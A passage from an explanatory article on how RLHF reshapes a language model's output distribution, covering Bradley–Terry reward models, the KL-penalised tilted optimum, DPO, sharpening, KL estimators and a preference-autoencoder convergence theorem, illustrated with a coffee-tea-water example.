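# How reinforcement learning from human feedback reshapes a language model's output distribution: the theoretical models and their tests

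## Language models as probability distributions, and how human comparisons train them

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and a training algorithm then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, into InstructGPT, which followed instructions, and then used nearly the same procedure for ChatGPT. RLHF is now one of several training stages, alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result (Lambert, 2025).

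RLHF changes how good a model's answers are and how often it gives each possible answer. A body of theory makes exact predictions about these frequencies.

### The probability of an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To produce an answer, a program draws a token from those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x, made up of tokens t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, is therefore a product:

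π(y | x) = π(t₁ | x) × π(t₂ | x, t₁) × π(t₃ | x, t₁, t₂) × …

Suppose a model gives "Try" a probability of 0.5 as the first token, then "green" 0.1, then "tea" 0.8, and then the end marker 0.9. The answer "Try green tea" has probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.036. The letter π stands for "policy", which in reinforcement learning means a rule that gives each possible action a probability. In RLHF the action is usually the complete answer.

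The next-token probabilities add up to one at every step, so the probabilities of all complete answers also add up to one. Training therefore cannot make one answer more likely without making others less likely. The number of possible answers is very large. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), an early application of RLHF to language models, trained a model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens to write continuations of 24 tokens, which allows more than 10¹¹² different continuations of a single prompt.

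A case with three answers is easier to follow. The prompt is "Suggest a drink", and the only possible answers are coffee, tea and water. Before RLHF the model gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. (The example enlarges a coffee-or-tea prompt that Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) used in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*; water and the numbers are additions.)

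Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability:

H(π) = −Σ π(y | x) log π(y | x)

The sum is over all answers, and the logarithm is natural. For the drinks, H = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90. An even split between the three would give ln 3 ≈ 1.10, the maximum for three answers. A model that always said "coffee" would have an entropy of zero.

### From example answers to a reward model

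A language model trained only on web text is a poor assistant. Lambert points out that when asked for the capital of France, it may well continue with a question about the capital of Germany, because lists of such questions are common on the web. Supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of the standard recipe, addresses this by continuing the same next-token training on good answers to prompts. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors and used some 13,000 prompts at this stage. The resulting model is normally the reference model, π_ref, the starting point for the later stages.

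Good example answers are expensive to collect, and qualities like tone or creativity have no single right answer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. In an example they take from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on language models, someone asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. The person prefers an answer that names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source over one that reads "Jacob Zuma". People could instead score each answer, but Ziegler and colleagues found in early trials that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. They also found that comparisons were almost as useful as scores on synthetic tasks.

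The second stage turns such choices into numbers. It needs an assumption about how preferences produce choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each answer has a reward r(x, y), and the chance that a person prefers y to another answer y′ is

P(y preferred to y′ | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / (exp(r(x, y)) + exp(r(x, y′))) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a chance of one half, and a growing gap pushes the chance towards one. Put another way, the difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds that a person prefers the first answer.

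The same assumption extends to a choice among all the answers at once. Xiao and colleagues write the share of each answer as

p_H(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)) / Σ exp(r(x, y′))

where the sum runs over every possible answer y′. Suppose that for the drinks these human preference shares are 0.4 for coffee, 0.4 for tea and 0.2 for water. Rewards of ln 2, ln 2 and 0 produce exactly those shares, since the exponentials are 2, 2 and 1. They also fix the pairwise choices: people pick coffee over water two times in three, and split evenly between coffee and tea.

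Adding 10 to all three rewards would change none of this. Comparisons determine only the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, so a score of 3 on one prompt and 5 on another doesn't show which answer is better. Doubling the rewards, however, would give coffee four times the share of water instead of twice. Ouyang and colleagues only shifted their rewards, but Ziegler and colleagues also rescaled theirs to a variance of one. After that rescaling, a reward difference is no longer a log-odds, which matters for any theory that treats exponentiated reward differences as odds.

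Nobody observes r directly. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with its output layer replaced by one that produces a single number, and training adjusts it to minimise

L(r) = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))]

Here y_w is the answer the person preferred, y_l is the one they rejected, and E is the average over the collected comparisons. If coffee's reward exceeds water's by ln 2, the loss is −ln(2/3) ≈ 0.41 for each comparison that coffee wins and −ln(1/3) ≈ 1.10 for each one that water wins. When coffee wins two thirds of the time, this gap gives the lowest average loss. If coffee won every time, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, so no finite gap would minimize it. Under this theory, comparisons can therefore show how much better one answer is than another only if people are sometimes inconsistent or disagree.

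Labellers sometimes disagree about which answer is better. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labellers to rank between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Two labellers agreed on about 73% of comparisons. In a side experiment, reward models predicted the choices of labellers in their training data 72% of the time and those of other labellers 70% of the time, which is close to the rate at which labellers agreed with one another.

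The Bradley–Terry formula treats all disagreement alike. It gives the same rewards whether a 2:1 split means that everyone wavers or that two thirds of people firmly want coffee. It also can't represent circular preferences, since no set of numbers can make coffee beat tea, tea beat water and water beat coffee. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, therefore treats the formula as a local approximation to a messier process in which labels also depend on fatigue, instructions and people's differing values.

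### The objective with its penalty

The third stage changes the language model itself. Training it only to maximise the average reward of its answers can eliminate answers that many people prefer. Xiao and colleagues observe that if 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, the policy with the highest average reward gives the first answer every time. Among the drinks, coffee and tea tie for the highest reward, so any mixture of the two would be optimal and water would vanish, though one person in five would choose it. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, stress that this collapse onto the highest-reward answers follows from the aim itself, and would happen even with perfect rewards and perfect exploration.

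RLHF therefore adds a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. If a policy gave the drinks in their human shares, its divergence from the reference would be 0.4 ln(0.4/0.6) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1) ≈ 0.092. The order of the two distributions matters. A policy that always answered "coffee" would have a divergence from the reference of ln(1/0.6) ≈ 0.51, but with the order reversed the divergence would be infinite, because the reference sometimes gives answers that the policy never gives. RLHF uses the first order, which averages over the policy's own answers, so the divergence stays finite even if the policy abandons an answer altogether.

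The objective is then to find the policy that maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average is over prompts and over the policy's own answers to them, and the divergence is likewise an average over prompts. The penalty weight β is a positive number that the developer chooses, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) still starts from this same objective. Written out, the penalty term −β KL(π ‖ π_ref) equals β H(π) + β E[log π_ref(y | x)]. One part favours spreading probability widely. The other favours answers that the reference model already considered likely, whatever people think of them.

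In practice nobody computes these sums, because there are too many possible answers. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm subtracts β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) from the score. The algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens in answers that did better than expected, lowers it for the tokens in the others, and repeats. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update and uses an extra model to estimate the expected score. According to *The Flip Side of RLHF*, many recent systems drop the extra model and estimate the expected score from groups of sampled answers. Training can also depart from the formula, as it did for the main InstructGPT models, whose objective had a third term that rewarded them for still predicting ordinary pretraining text well. Most of the theory leaves this term out.

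*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which fits the policy directly to the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss with β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)), and in theory it has the same optimum as the objective above.

Researchers have given several reasons for the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues added it to stop the policy from exploiting mistakes in the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues also used it to keep the text coherent and on topic, since their labellers judged only its style. Korbak and colleagues argue that the penalty is what gives training a target distribution. If they are right, β and π_ref help determine what the trained model will say, and how often, even when the policy would neither exploit the reward model nor drift into incoherent or off-topic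 text.

The drinks example suggests this too. With β set to 1, the untouched reference model gets an average reward of 0.9 × ln 2 ≈ 0.62 and incurs no penalty. A policy that suggested each drink as often as people prefer it would get only 0.8 × ln 2 ≈ 0.55, because it suggests water more often, and the penalty would subtract another 0.09. The standard objective therefore scores the policy that matches human preferences below the unchanged reference model.

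Whether that is a defect depends on the prompt. Proportional answers look sensible when the prompt is about drinks, but Rafailov and colleagues say that if half of people believe some misconception, a model should certainly not assert it half the time. Given this objective, what distribution should RLHF produce, and does it produce that distribution?

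## The optimum of RLHF: the reference distribution reweighted by reward

The penalised objective has exactly one optimal policy, called the tilted distribution. Each answer's probability under this policy is its probability under the reference model multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. This makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely than under the reference model, but an answer's final probability still depends on its reference probability.

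Without the penalty, the optimum puts all the probability on the top-scoring answer, even if its lead is small, because moving probability from a lower-scoring answer to a higher-scoring one always raises the average reward.

When two answers earn the same reward, as coffee and tea do, the unpenalised objective has the same value however the policy divides probability between them. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, notes that such ties are unavoidable when a program marks answers only as right or wrong, so a policy that always gives one correct solution scores as well as one that spreads over all of them. Policies trained this way still often concentrate on a few solutions, and *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* also attributes this to the objective.

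### Deriving the tilted distribution

For a single prompt, the penalised objective written out in full is

J(π) = Σ π(y | x) [r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))]

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y | x) log(π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β)))

This is almost a KL divergence. The only obstacle is that the expression under π doesn't sum to one over all answers. Call its sum Z(x). It depends on the prompt, the reference model, the rewards and β, but not on the policy. Dividing by it gives a proper distribution,

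π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The policy now appears only in the last term. That term is zero when π equals π* and lowers the score otherwise, so π* is the only optimum, and its score is β log Z(x). The argument requires Z(x) to be finite, which it is whenever the rewards have an upper limit. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) explains why the result extends from one prompt to many. The full objective is an average of separate problems, one per prompt, so a policy that is optimal for every prompt also maximizes the full objective.

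For the drinks at β = 1, the multiplier exp(r/β) is 2 for coffee, 2 for tea and 1 for water. Multiplying by the reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gives 1.2, 0.6 and 0.1, which add up to Z = 1.9. Halving β squares the multipliers, to 4, 4 and 1.

| | Coffee | Tea | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
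| Limit as β approaches 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Human preference shares | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The identity explains the scores in the previous section. At β = 1, the optimum scores ln 1.9 ≈ 0.64. The unchanged reference model scores 0.62, and the policy that copies the human shares scores 0.46 after its penalty. They score about 0.02 and 0.18 less than the optimum, and these gaps equal their divergences from it.

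### What happens to the odds

Z(x) is impossible to compute for a real language model, since it sums over every possible answer. It cancels, however, when one answer's probability is divided by another's. Taking logarithms and leaving out the prompt,

log(π*(y)/π*(y′)) = log(π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)) + (r(y) − r(y′))/β

The log odds between two responses after training equal their log odds before, plus their reward difference divided by β. The odds of coffee over water start at 6:1, and the optimum raises them to 12:1 at β = 1 and 24:1 at β = 0.5. Only the ratio r/β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β, and a value of β is hard to interpret without the scale of the rewards.

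Equally rewarded answers keep the relative odds they had in the reference distribution. Coffee stays twice as likely as tea for every β, even though people are evenly split between them. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, stress that weakening the penalty therefore doesn't make a rare correct solution more likely relative to a common one. Tea would become as likely as coffee only if its reward were higher by β ln 2.

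The reference model can outweigh the reward. Suppose the answer people prefer has a reward ln 2 higher than its rival's, but the reference model gives it odds of only 1:6 against that rival. At β = 1 the optimum raises those odds to 1:3, and the preferred answer becomes the more likely one only when β is below about 0.39. In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that, in general, the optimum still favours the less preferred answer whenever the reference model's log odds against the preferred answer exceed the reward difference divided by β.

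An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, because the reweighting only multiplies probabilities. Actual networks give every sequence of tokens some probability, though, and the exponential multiplier can be very large. With a reward of 1 for success, 0 for failure and β = 0.05, the multiplier for a success is e²⁰, or about 485 million. A successful answer that the reference model would produce once in 100 million attempts would then have a probability of 83% at the optimum. This calculation doesn't show whether training would ever find that answer.

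The formula also predicts how far the optimum moves as the penalty weakens. According to *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026), the divergence from the reference model never falls as 1/β grows, and its derivative with respect to 1/β is 1/β times the variance of the reward under the tilted policy. In the drinks example, the divergence is 0.015 at β = 1 and 0.040 at β = 0.5. It can never exceed ln(1/0.9) ≈ 0.105, the value it approaches as the probability of water goes to zero, because the other answers have equal rewards and keep their relative probabilities.

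### Running the formula backwards: DPO

Rafailov and colleagues obtained DPO by solving the same formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The Z(x) term cancels in the reward differences in the Bradley–Terry loss, leaving the DPO loss. Any policy then implies the reward for which it would be optimal, up to a constant for each prompt.

Yang and colleagues argue that this equivalence with RLHF holds only if the RLHF optimum ranks every pair of answers as people do. That claim seems too strong. The optimum's log odds between two answers, minus the reference model's, equal the reward difference divided by β whether or not the optimum ranks the pair correctly. With unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model, the tilted distribution therefore minimizes the DPO loss either way. Their practical worry remains valid, because DPO's loss measures improvement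 over the reference model and so can fall while the policy still gives the rejected answer more often than the preferred one.

### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues interpret the tilt as Bayes' rule, which updates a belief by multiplying its prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescaling. The reference model is the prior over answers, exp(r/β) is the strength of the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. The evidence is the assumption that the policy is optimal with respect to the reward, and β sets how much weight it gets. In this view, training is variational inference, which adjusts a distribution that is easy to sample from to match a hard-to-compute posterior as closely as possible.

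The main benefit they claim is a separation between defining the distribution a model should have and approximating it. For example, if a trained model's answers are too similar, either the target distribution was narrow or training failed to approximate a broad one, and the two problems have different remedies.

The posterior can also be approximated without training the language model. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and samples from the posterior directly. The method runs several copies of an agent in parallel, estimates at intermediate steps how promising each attempt is, then drops weak attempts and duplicates strong ones. On simulated shopping, science and crafting tasks, it beat prompting. With enough computation, it also beat group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm that compares each answer's score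 with those of other answers to the same prompt. These results show that the posterior is a useful target for designing methods. They are weaker evidence that the gains came from sampling the exact posterior, because the method can return the single best attempt instead of a random draw, and its estimator learns ordinary average rewards instead of the quantity the theory requires.

Korbak and colleagues also argue, using what they call a double dissociation, that divergence minimisation rather than reward maximisation accounts for RLHF's success. Maximising reward without minimising the divergence leads to degenerate text, as researchers had reported in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation. Divergence minimisation works well without reinforcement learning. Generative distributional control (GDC), which minimises a different divergence, gets results comparable to RLHF's.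 Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), treats RLHF as a special case of a strictly broader family of distribution-matching methods.

The argument is less decisive than it looks. By the identity above, maximising penalised reward and minimising the divergence from π* are the same operation, so RLHF's success can't favour one description over the other. The argument therefore depends on the comparison with neighbouring methods, and the first half of that comparison has weakened. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) cites several projects that improved language models with no KL penalty, and its own mathematics experiments did the same. Those runs end after a limited number of steps, so they don't refute the claim about the unpenalised optimum, but they suggest that the penalty isn't always what makes reinforcement learning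 work. As for the second half, minimising a divergence from a tilted target still uses the reward, because the reward is part of the target's definition.

Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as β. It also doesn't explain, they acknowledge, why average reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the reference model during RLHF training, as Bai and colleagues found in 2022.

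The tilt can produce that pattern. As λ = 1/β grows, the optimum's average reward rises at a rate equal to the reward's variance, while the divergence rises at λ times the variance. If the variance stays constant at s², the reward has gained λs² and the divergence is λ²s²/2, so the gain is s√2 times the square root of the divergence. The match is only suggestive, because the calculation describes finished runs with different penalties, whereas Bai and colleagues were following runs in progress.

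### Conditioning, sharpening and the forward divergence

Several other operations on a distribution resemble tilting, and discussions of RLHF often run them together.

Conditioning keeps the answers that pass some test, removes the rest and rescales the probabilities. If the test is "a hot drink", coffee gets two thirds and tea one third. A tilt with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing adds 1/β to the log odds of passing, so it never removes an answer completely. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time would solve it 60% of the time at the optimum for β = 0.2, and 99.6% of the time for β = 0.1. Dymetman proves that this tilt approaches the conditioned distribution as β approaches zero. With graded rewards, the two differ. Conditioning on a score above some threshold preserves the old odds among all the answers that pass, while a tilt with a very small β puts nearly all the probability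 on the answers with the highest score.

Sharpening uses no reward. It raises the reference probabilities to a power α greater than one and rescales them, so likely answers become likelier. With α = 2, the probabilities of the three drinks become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Coffee's odds against tea go from 2:1 to 4:1, whereas a tilt would keep them at 2:1 because the two drinks have equal reward. Comparing equally rewarded answers is therefore a good way to tell the two operations apart. They coincide if the reward is log π_ref, since the tilt is then the reference distribution raised to the power 1 + 1/β and rescaled. So a reward model that simply favoured text already likely under the reference model would sharpen the reference distribution.

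Mittal and colleagues compared sharpening with learning from a task reward by changing only the reward and the penalty in a single training procedure. They trained models of three to four billion parameters on mathematics problems. Rewarding correct answers, with no penalty, raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark from 58.3% to 66.9%. Training the model to maximise the likelihood of its answers under the original model raised accuracy to 63.5% at the best checkpoint, but accuracy then fell to 19.6%.

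The sharpening objective kept rising during the collapse, so the problem was the optimum itself. Each extra token lowers an answer's probability, so the most likely answers are short. When the researchers trained on answers of fixed length, accuracy ended at 60.0%. In runs that combined a sharpened reference model with the task reward, results improved and became more stable as β fell.

Sharpening sometimes did well without training. Beam search, which looks for high-probability answers as the model writes, reached 69.2% on the same benchmark, more than the trained model. But it did worse than ordinary sampling on harder competition problems, where training on the task reward consistently did better than sharpening. This suggests that learning from rewards has effects beyond sharpening, at least for small models on mathematics.

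RLHF and GDC also differ in the order of the two distributions in the divergence. RLHF minimises the reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ π*), which averages over the policy's own answers. GDC minimises the forward divergence, KL(π* ‖ π), which averages over the target's answers and so penalises a policy heavily for missing any of them. Ordinary supervised training also minimises the forward divergence, with a dataset as its target. Both divergences are zero at π*, so the choice matters only when a policy can't match the target exactly. This is always the case when the target is a conditioned distribution, which gives failing answers zero probability, because any standard network gives them some. The reverse divergence is then infinite, and Dymetman concludes that only the forward divergence can be used to train directly towards such a target.

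### Can a network represent the optimum?

The derivation lets the policy be any distribution, but a real policy is a network with a fixed number of parameters, shared among all prompts, that generates one token at a time.

The last restriction is hard to satisfy because the tilt applies to whole answers. The network must choose each token with probability proportional to its reference probability times the average of exp(r/β) over everything the reference model might write afterwards. Suppose a model writes "hot" or "cold" before naming the drink. At β = 1, the tilt raises the probability of "hot" from 0.90 to 0.95. In an essay or a proof, the probabilities of the first words must reflect the likely rewards of a great many endings.

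When the network can't represent the optimum, the identity still implies that the best policy it can represent is the one with the smallest reverse divergence from π*. Dymetman shows that this policy can be a poor substitute for the optimum. In his example, three of five answers are correct, and the conditioned distribution gives them probabilities of 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. One available policy stays close to those proportions but is correct 93% of the time. Another puts 0.88 on a single answer and is correct 98% of the time. The second scores higher on the objective once β falls below about 0.06, because the five-point gain in accuracy then outweighs the policy's greater divergence from the reference model. Lowering β may thus move a limited network away from the distribution that the theory predicts and towards a few safe answers.

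### Does training reach it?

Training can only reinforce answers that the policy produces. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by changing the starting distribution. Models were rewarded only when their output contained the whole of a chosen film quotation, with a small penalty for length. Some models started unmodified, some first had supervised training that made the quotation more likely, and some first had training that suppressed it.

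If every run had reached the optimum with the same β, the log odds of the quotation would have risen by about 1/β each time, whatever the starting point. The last column below is calculated from the probabilities the researchers measured.

| Model and starting point | Before | After | Rise in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, unmodified | 3.52% | 99.9% | 10.2 |
| Qwen2-7B, made more likely | 28.75% | 99.6% | 6.4 |
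| Qwen3-1.7B, unmodified | 0.48% | 10.0% | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, made more likely | 14.04% | 98.7% | 6.1 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, unmodified | 0.31% | 0.71% | 0.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B, made more likely | 7.96% | 92.5% | 5.0 |

The rises are far from equal. The length penalty, different settings, or the difficulty of measuring odds near 100% may explain some of the spread, but they seem unlikely to account for a rise of 0.8 against 5.0 in the same small model. The simpler explanation, given by Clay and colleagues, is that the model produced the quotation too rarely to learn from it. Where the quotation never appeared in 10,000 samples before training, as in all the suppressed models and the unmodified Qwen3-8B, it never appeared after training either. In the theory, a tiny probability is very different from zero, but in a training run of ordinary length the two can have the same result.

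A second experiment supports this explanation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved one competition problem 3.9% of the time before training and 10.2% after training with a reward for the correct final answer. With partial credit for intermediate steps, it reached 92.2%. Partial credit adds weight to incomplete solutions in the tilted distribution, so if the reward for the complete solution stays the same, that solution's share of the optimum can only shrink. Unless its reward also increased, the improvement came from making the complete solution easier to find.

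Another check uses the fact that tilts accumulate. If a developer trains a policy to its optimum, makes the result the new reference model, and trains again with the same reward, then after k rounds the answer probabilities carry a factor of exp(kr/β), the same factor as a single run with a penalty of β/k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives this and tests it. The learned reward matched the prediction, but the true reward was significantly higher with repeated resets than with a smaller β. Identical distributions would have the same true reward, so at least one of the procedures failed to reach the predicted optimum, even though the learned reward gave no sign of this.

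The theory also implies that a weaker penalty increases both the divergence and the average reward. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) varied the penalty for PPO and for a new algorithm, and plotted the final reward against the final divergence. The reward didn't rise steadily with the divergence. The paper attributes this to statistical noise in training, which is plausible. If so, a single trained model may lie some way off the theoretical curve.

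### When the code optimises something else

A run can also miss the tilted distribution because its updates don't follow the stated objective. Training uses sampled tokens to estimate the divergence. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examines two popular estimators. K1 is log(π/π_ref) for the sampled token. K3 is ρ − 1 − log ρ, where ρ = π_ref/π, and it usually varies less from sample to sample. Both give the right divergence on average, but that doesn't guarantee the right gradient, the direction in which to change the network.

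The gradient depends on where the estimate enters. InstructGPT subtracted the penalty from the reward. GRPO made it popular to put the penalty into the loss function and differentiate it there, which misses the fact that changing the policy also changes which tokens it samples. Shah and colleagues worked out the consequences for the case in which the current policy writes all the training answers:

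- K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient.
- K1 in the loss has an average gradient of zero, so it adds noise but no penalty.
- K3 in the reward gives a wrong gradient, and training partly or completely collapsed at every penalty weight they tried.
- K3 in the loss, the usual choice with GRPO, gives the gradient of a forward divergence at each token.

Training with K3 in the loss is stable but has a different optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues show that a forward-KL penalty changes the target distribution. For single-token answers, setting the gradient to zero gives a multiplier of β/(c − r) in place of exp(r/β)/Z, where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. If each drink is one token and β = 0.1, water ends up with a probability of about 0.013, compared with about 0.0001 under the tilt. Coffee and tea keep their 2:1 odds in both cases, so comparing only those two would not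 reveal the difference.

In mathematics training with Qwen2.5-7B and β = 0.05, K1 in the reward scored higher than K3 in the loss, by a relative average of 6% on similar problems and 19% on university physics, chemistry and biology questions. When an older copy of the policy wrote the training answers, as often happens in large runs, none of the four arrangements is exact. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to reweight the samples to recover the intended gradient. A reported β therefore identifies the target distribution only if the implementation is also known.

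### A direct test

All these checks look at averages or at a single answer. The formula makes a much more detailed prediction:

log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) = r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

For any one prompt, a plot of the log probability ratio against the reward should be a straight line with slope 1/β. The line's height may vary between prompts because Z(x) does, but the slope should be the same. The plot requires the policy, the reference model, β, and the reward model with the scaling used in training. The sampled answers should include some from the reference model, because the policy's own samples will rarely include answers that training has made unlikely. For a model trained with DPO, the rewards must come from a separate source, because DPO defines its reward as β times this log ratio, which would make the line straight by construction.

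If the line's slope were below 1/β, that would suggest that training had stopped early. A forward-KL penalty would bend the line upwards at high rewards, at least for single-token answers. Sharpening would make the log ratio depend on log π_ref even among answers with equal rewards, with a coefficient of α − 1, whereas the tilt predicts a coefficient of zero.

Published measurements of this slope are hard to find. The closest work is *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024), which developed a way to estimate the divergence between a trained model and its tilted target in both directions. The reverse divergence is large when the model gives answers that are rare under the target, and the forward divergence is large when the model has dropped answers that the target keeps. The paper proposes using these estimates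 to diagnose such omissions in methods like PPO. They would show how far a model is from the tilt, but only the plot would show which answers are responsible.

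## RLHF as an autoencoder of human preferences

The tilted distribution depends partly on the reference model, so it generally differs from the proportions in which people prefer the answers. *Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng et al., 2025) gives conditions under which a trained model's output would match those proportions. It likens RLHF to an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to reproduce its input from a compressed version. In this analogy, comparisons compress human preferences into a reward model, and policy training expands the reward model into a distribution over answers. The goal is distributional consistency, meaning that the trained model's output distribution converges to the human preference distribution, p_H, as the number of comparisons grows.

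### What an autoencoder does

An autoencoder has three main components: an encoder, a latent representation (or code) and a decoder (Michelucci, *An Introduction to Autoencoders*, 2022). The encoder turns an input x into a code z, and the decoder turns z into a reconstruction x̂. In the standard design, the code has far fewer dimensions than the input (*Simplex Autoencoders*, 2023). Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the reconstruction error, typically the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖².

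Suppose the inputs are pairs of numbers, and the second number is usually about twice the first. An encoder could store a pair (a, b) as the single number z = (a + 2b)/5, and a decoder could return (z, 2z). The pair (3, 6) becomes 3 and comes back unchanged. The pair (3, 7) becomes 3.4 and comes back as (3.4, 6.8), with a squared error of 0.2. More training examples wouldn't remove such errors, because the encoder stores only one number per pair.

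### From preferences to comparisons and back

Qiu and colleagues consider one prompt at a time. The input to their autoencoder is p_H, the probabilities with which an idealised person, whose behaviour agrees perfectly with collective human preferences, would give each possible answer. The paper leaves open how to combine many people's preferences into one such distribution, which is a question for social choice theory.

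The idealised human reward r_H is a rescaled logarithm of these probabilities, with a constant β:

p_H(y) = exp(β r_H(y)) / Σ exp(β r_H(y′))

An evaluator sees two answers, y_A and y_B, and gives a number, δ, for how strongly they prefer y_A. These judgements are noisy and follow a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal) with centre log(p_H(y_A)/p_H(y_B)) and scale 1/β. Real datasets usually record only a few grades of preference, or just the winner, which the paper treats as rounded versions of δ.

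With β = 1 and the human shares of 0.4 for coffee, 0.4 for tea and 0.2 for water, judgements of coffee against water centre on ln 2 ≈ 0.69 and are positive two times in three, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. A single judgement is a noisy estimate of this gap, with a standard deviation of about 1.8. Estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 300 independent judgements of this pair, or about 450 if evaluators record only the winner.

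Training then runs in the opposite direction. A reward model r_RM estimates r_H from the judgements, and reinforcement learning turns r_RM into the language model's distribution, p_LM. The whole chain is

p_H → r_H → δ → r_RM → p_LM

The process moves from human judgment to training at δ. A different sample of comparisons would have produced a different reward model, so Qiu and colleagues treat the reward model's scores as random variables.

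### The convergence theorem

Their Theorem 3.1 has two conditions. The variance condition concerns the reward model. As the number of comparisons |D| grows,

sup Var[r_RM(y₁) | r_RM(y₂)] → 0

where "sup" means the largest value over all pairs of answers. In words, the score of any one answer eventually determines the score of every other. The condition is about pairs because comparisons never fix the overall level of the rewards.

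The entropy condition concerns the policy, which must maximise

E[r_RM(y)] + β H(p_LM)

This is a reward for high-scoring answers plus a bonus for variety, with no reference model. If both conditions hold, the theorem concludes that reward differences converge to the human ones,

r_RM(y₁) − r_RM(y₂) → r_H(y₁) − r_H(y₂)

and that p_LM converges to p_H. Most of the rest of the paper's theory bounds the variance, using a network that links related answers.

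The proof, in an appendix, starts with the rewards. The variance of a reward gap is the sum of two terms: the average variance that remains after fixing r_RM(y₂), and the variance of the gap's expected value as r_RM(y₂) changes. Qiu and colleagues take the gap to be independent of r_RM(y₂), which makes the latter term zero and leaves

Var[r_RM(y₁) − r_RM(y₂)] = E[Var[r_RM(y₁) | r_RM(y₂)]]

Under the variance condition, the right-hand side goes to zero. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability that the gap differs from its mean by ε or more is at most the gap's variance divided by ε². For a difference of 0.3 or more, this bound is about 11% when the variance is 0.01 and about 1.1% when it is 0.001.

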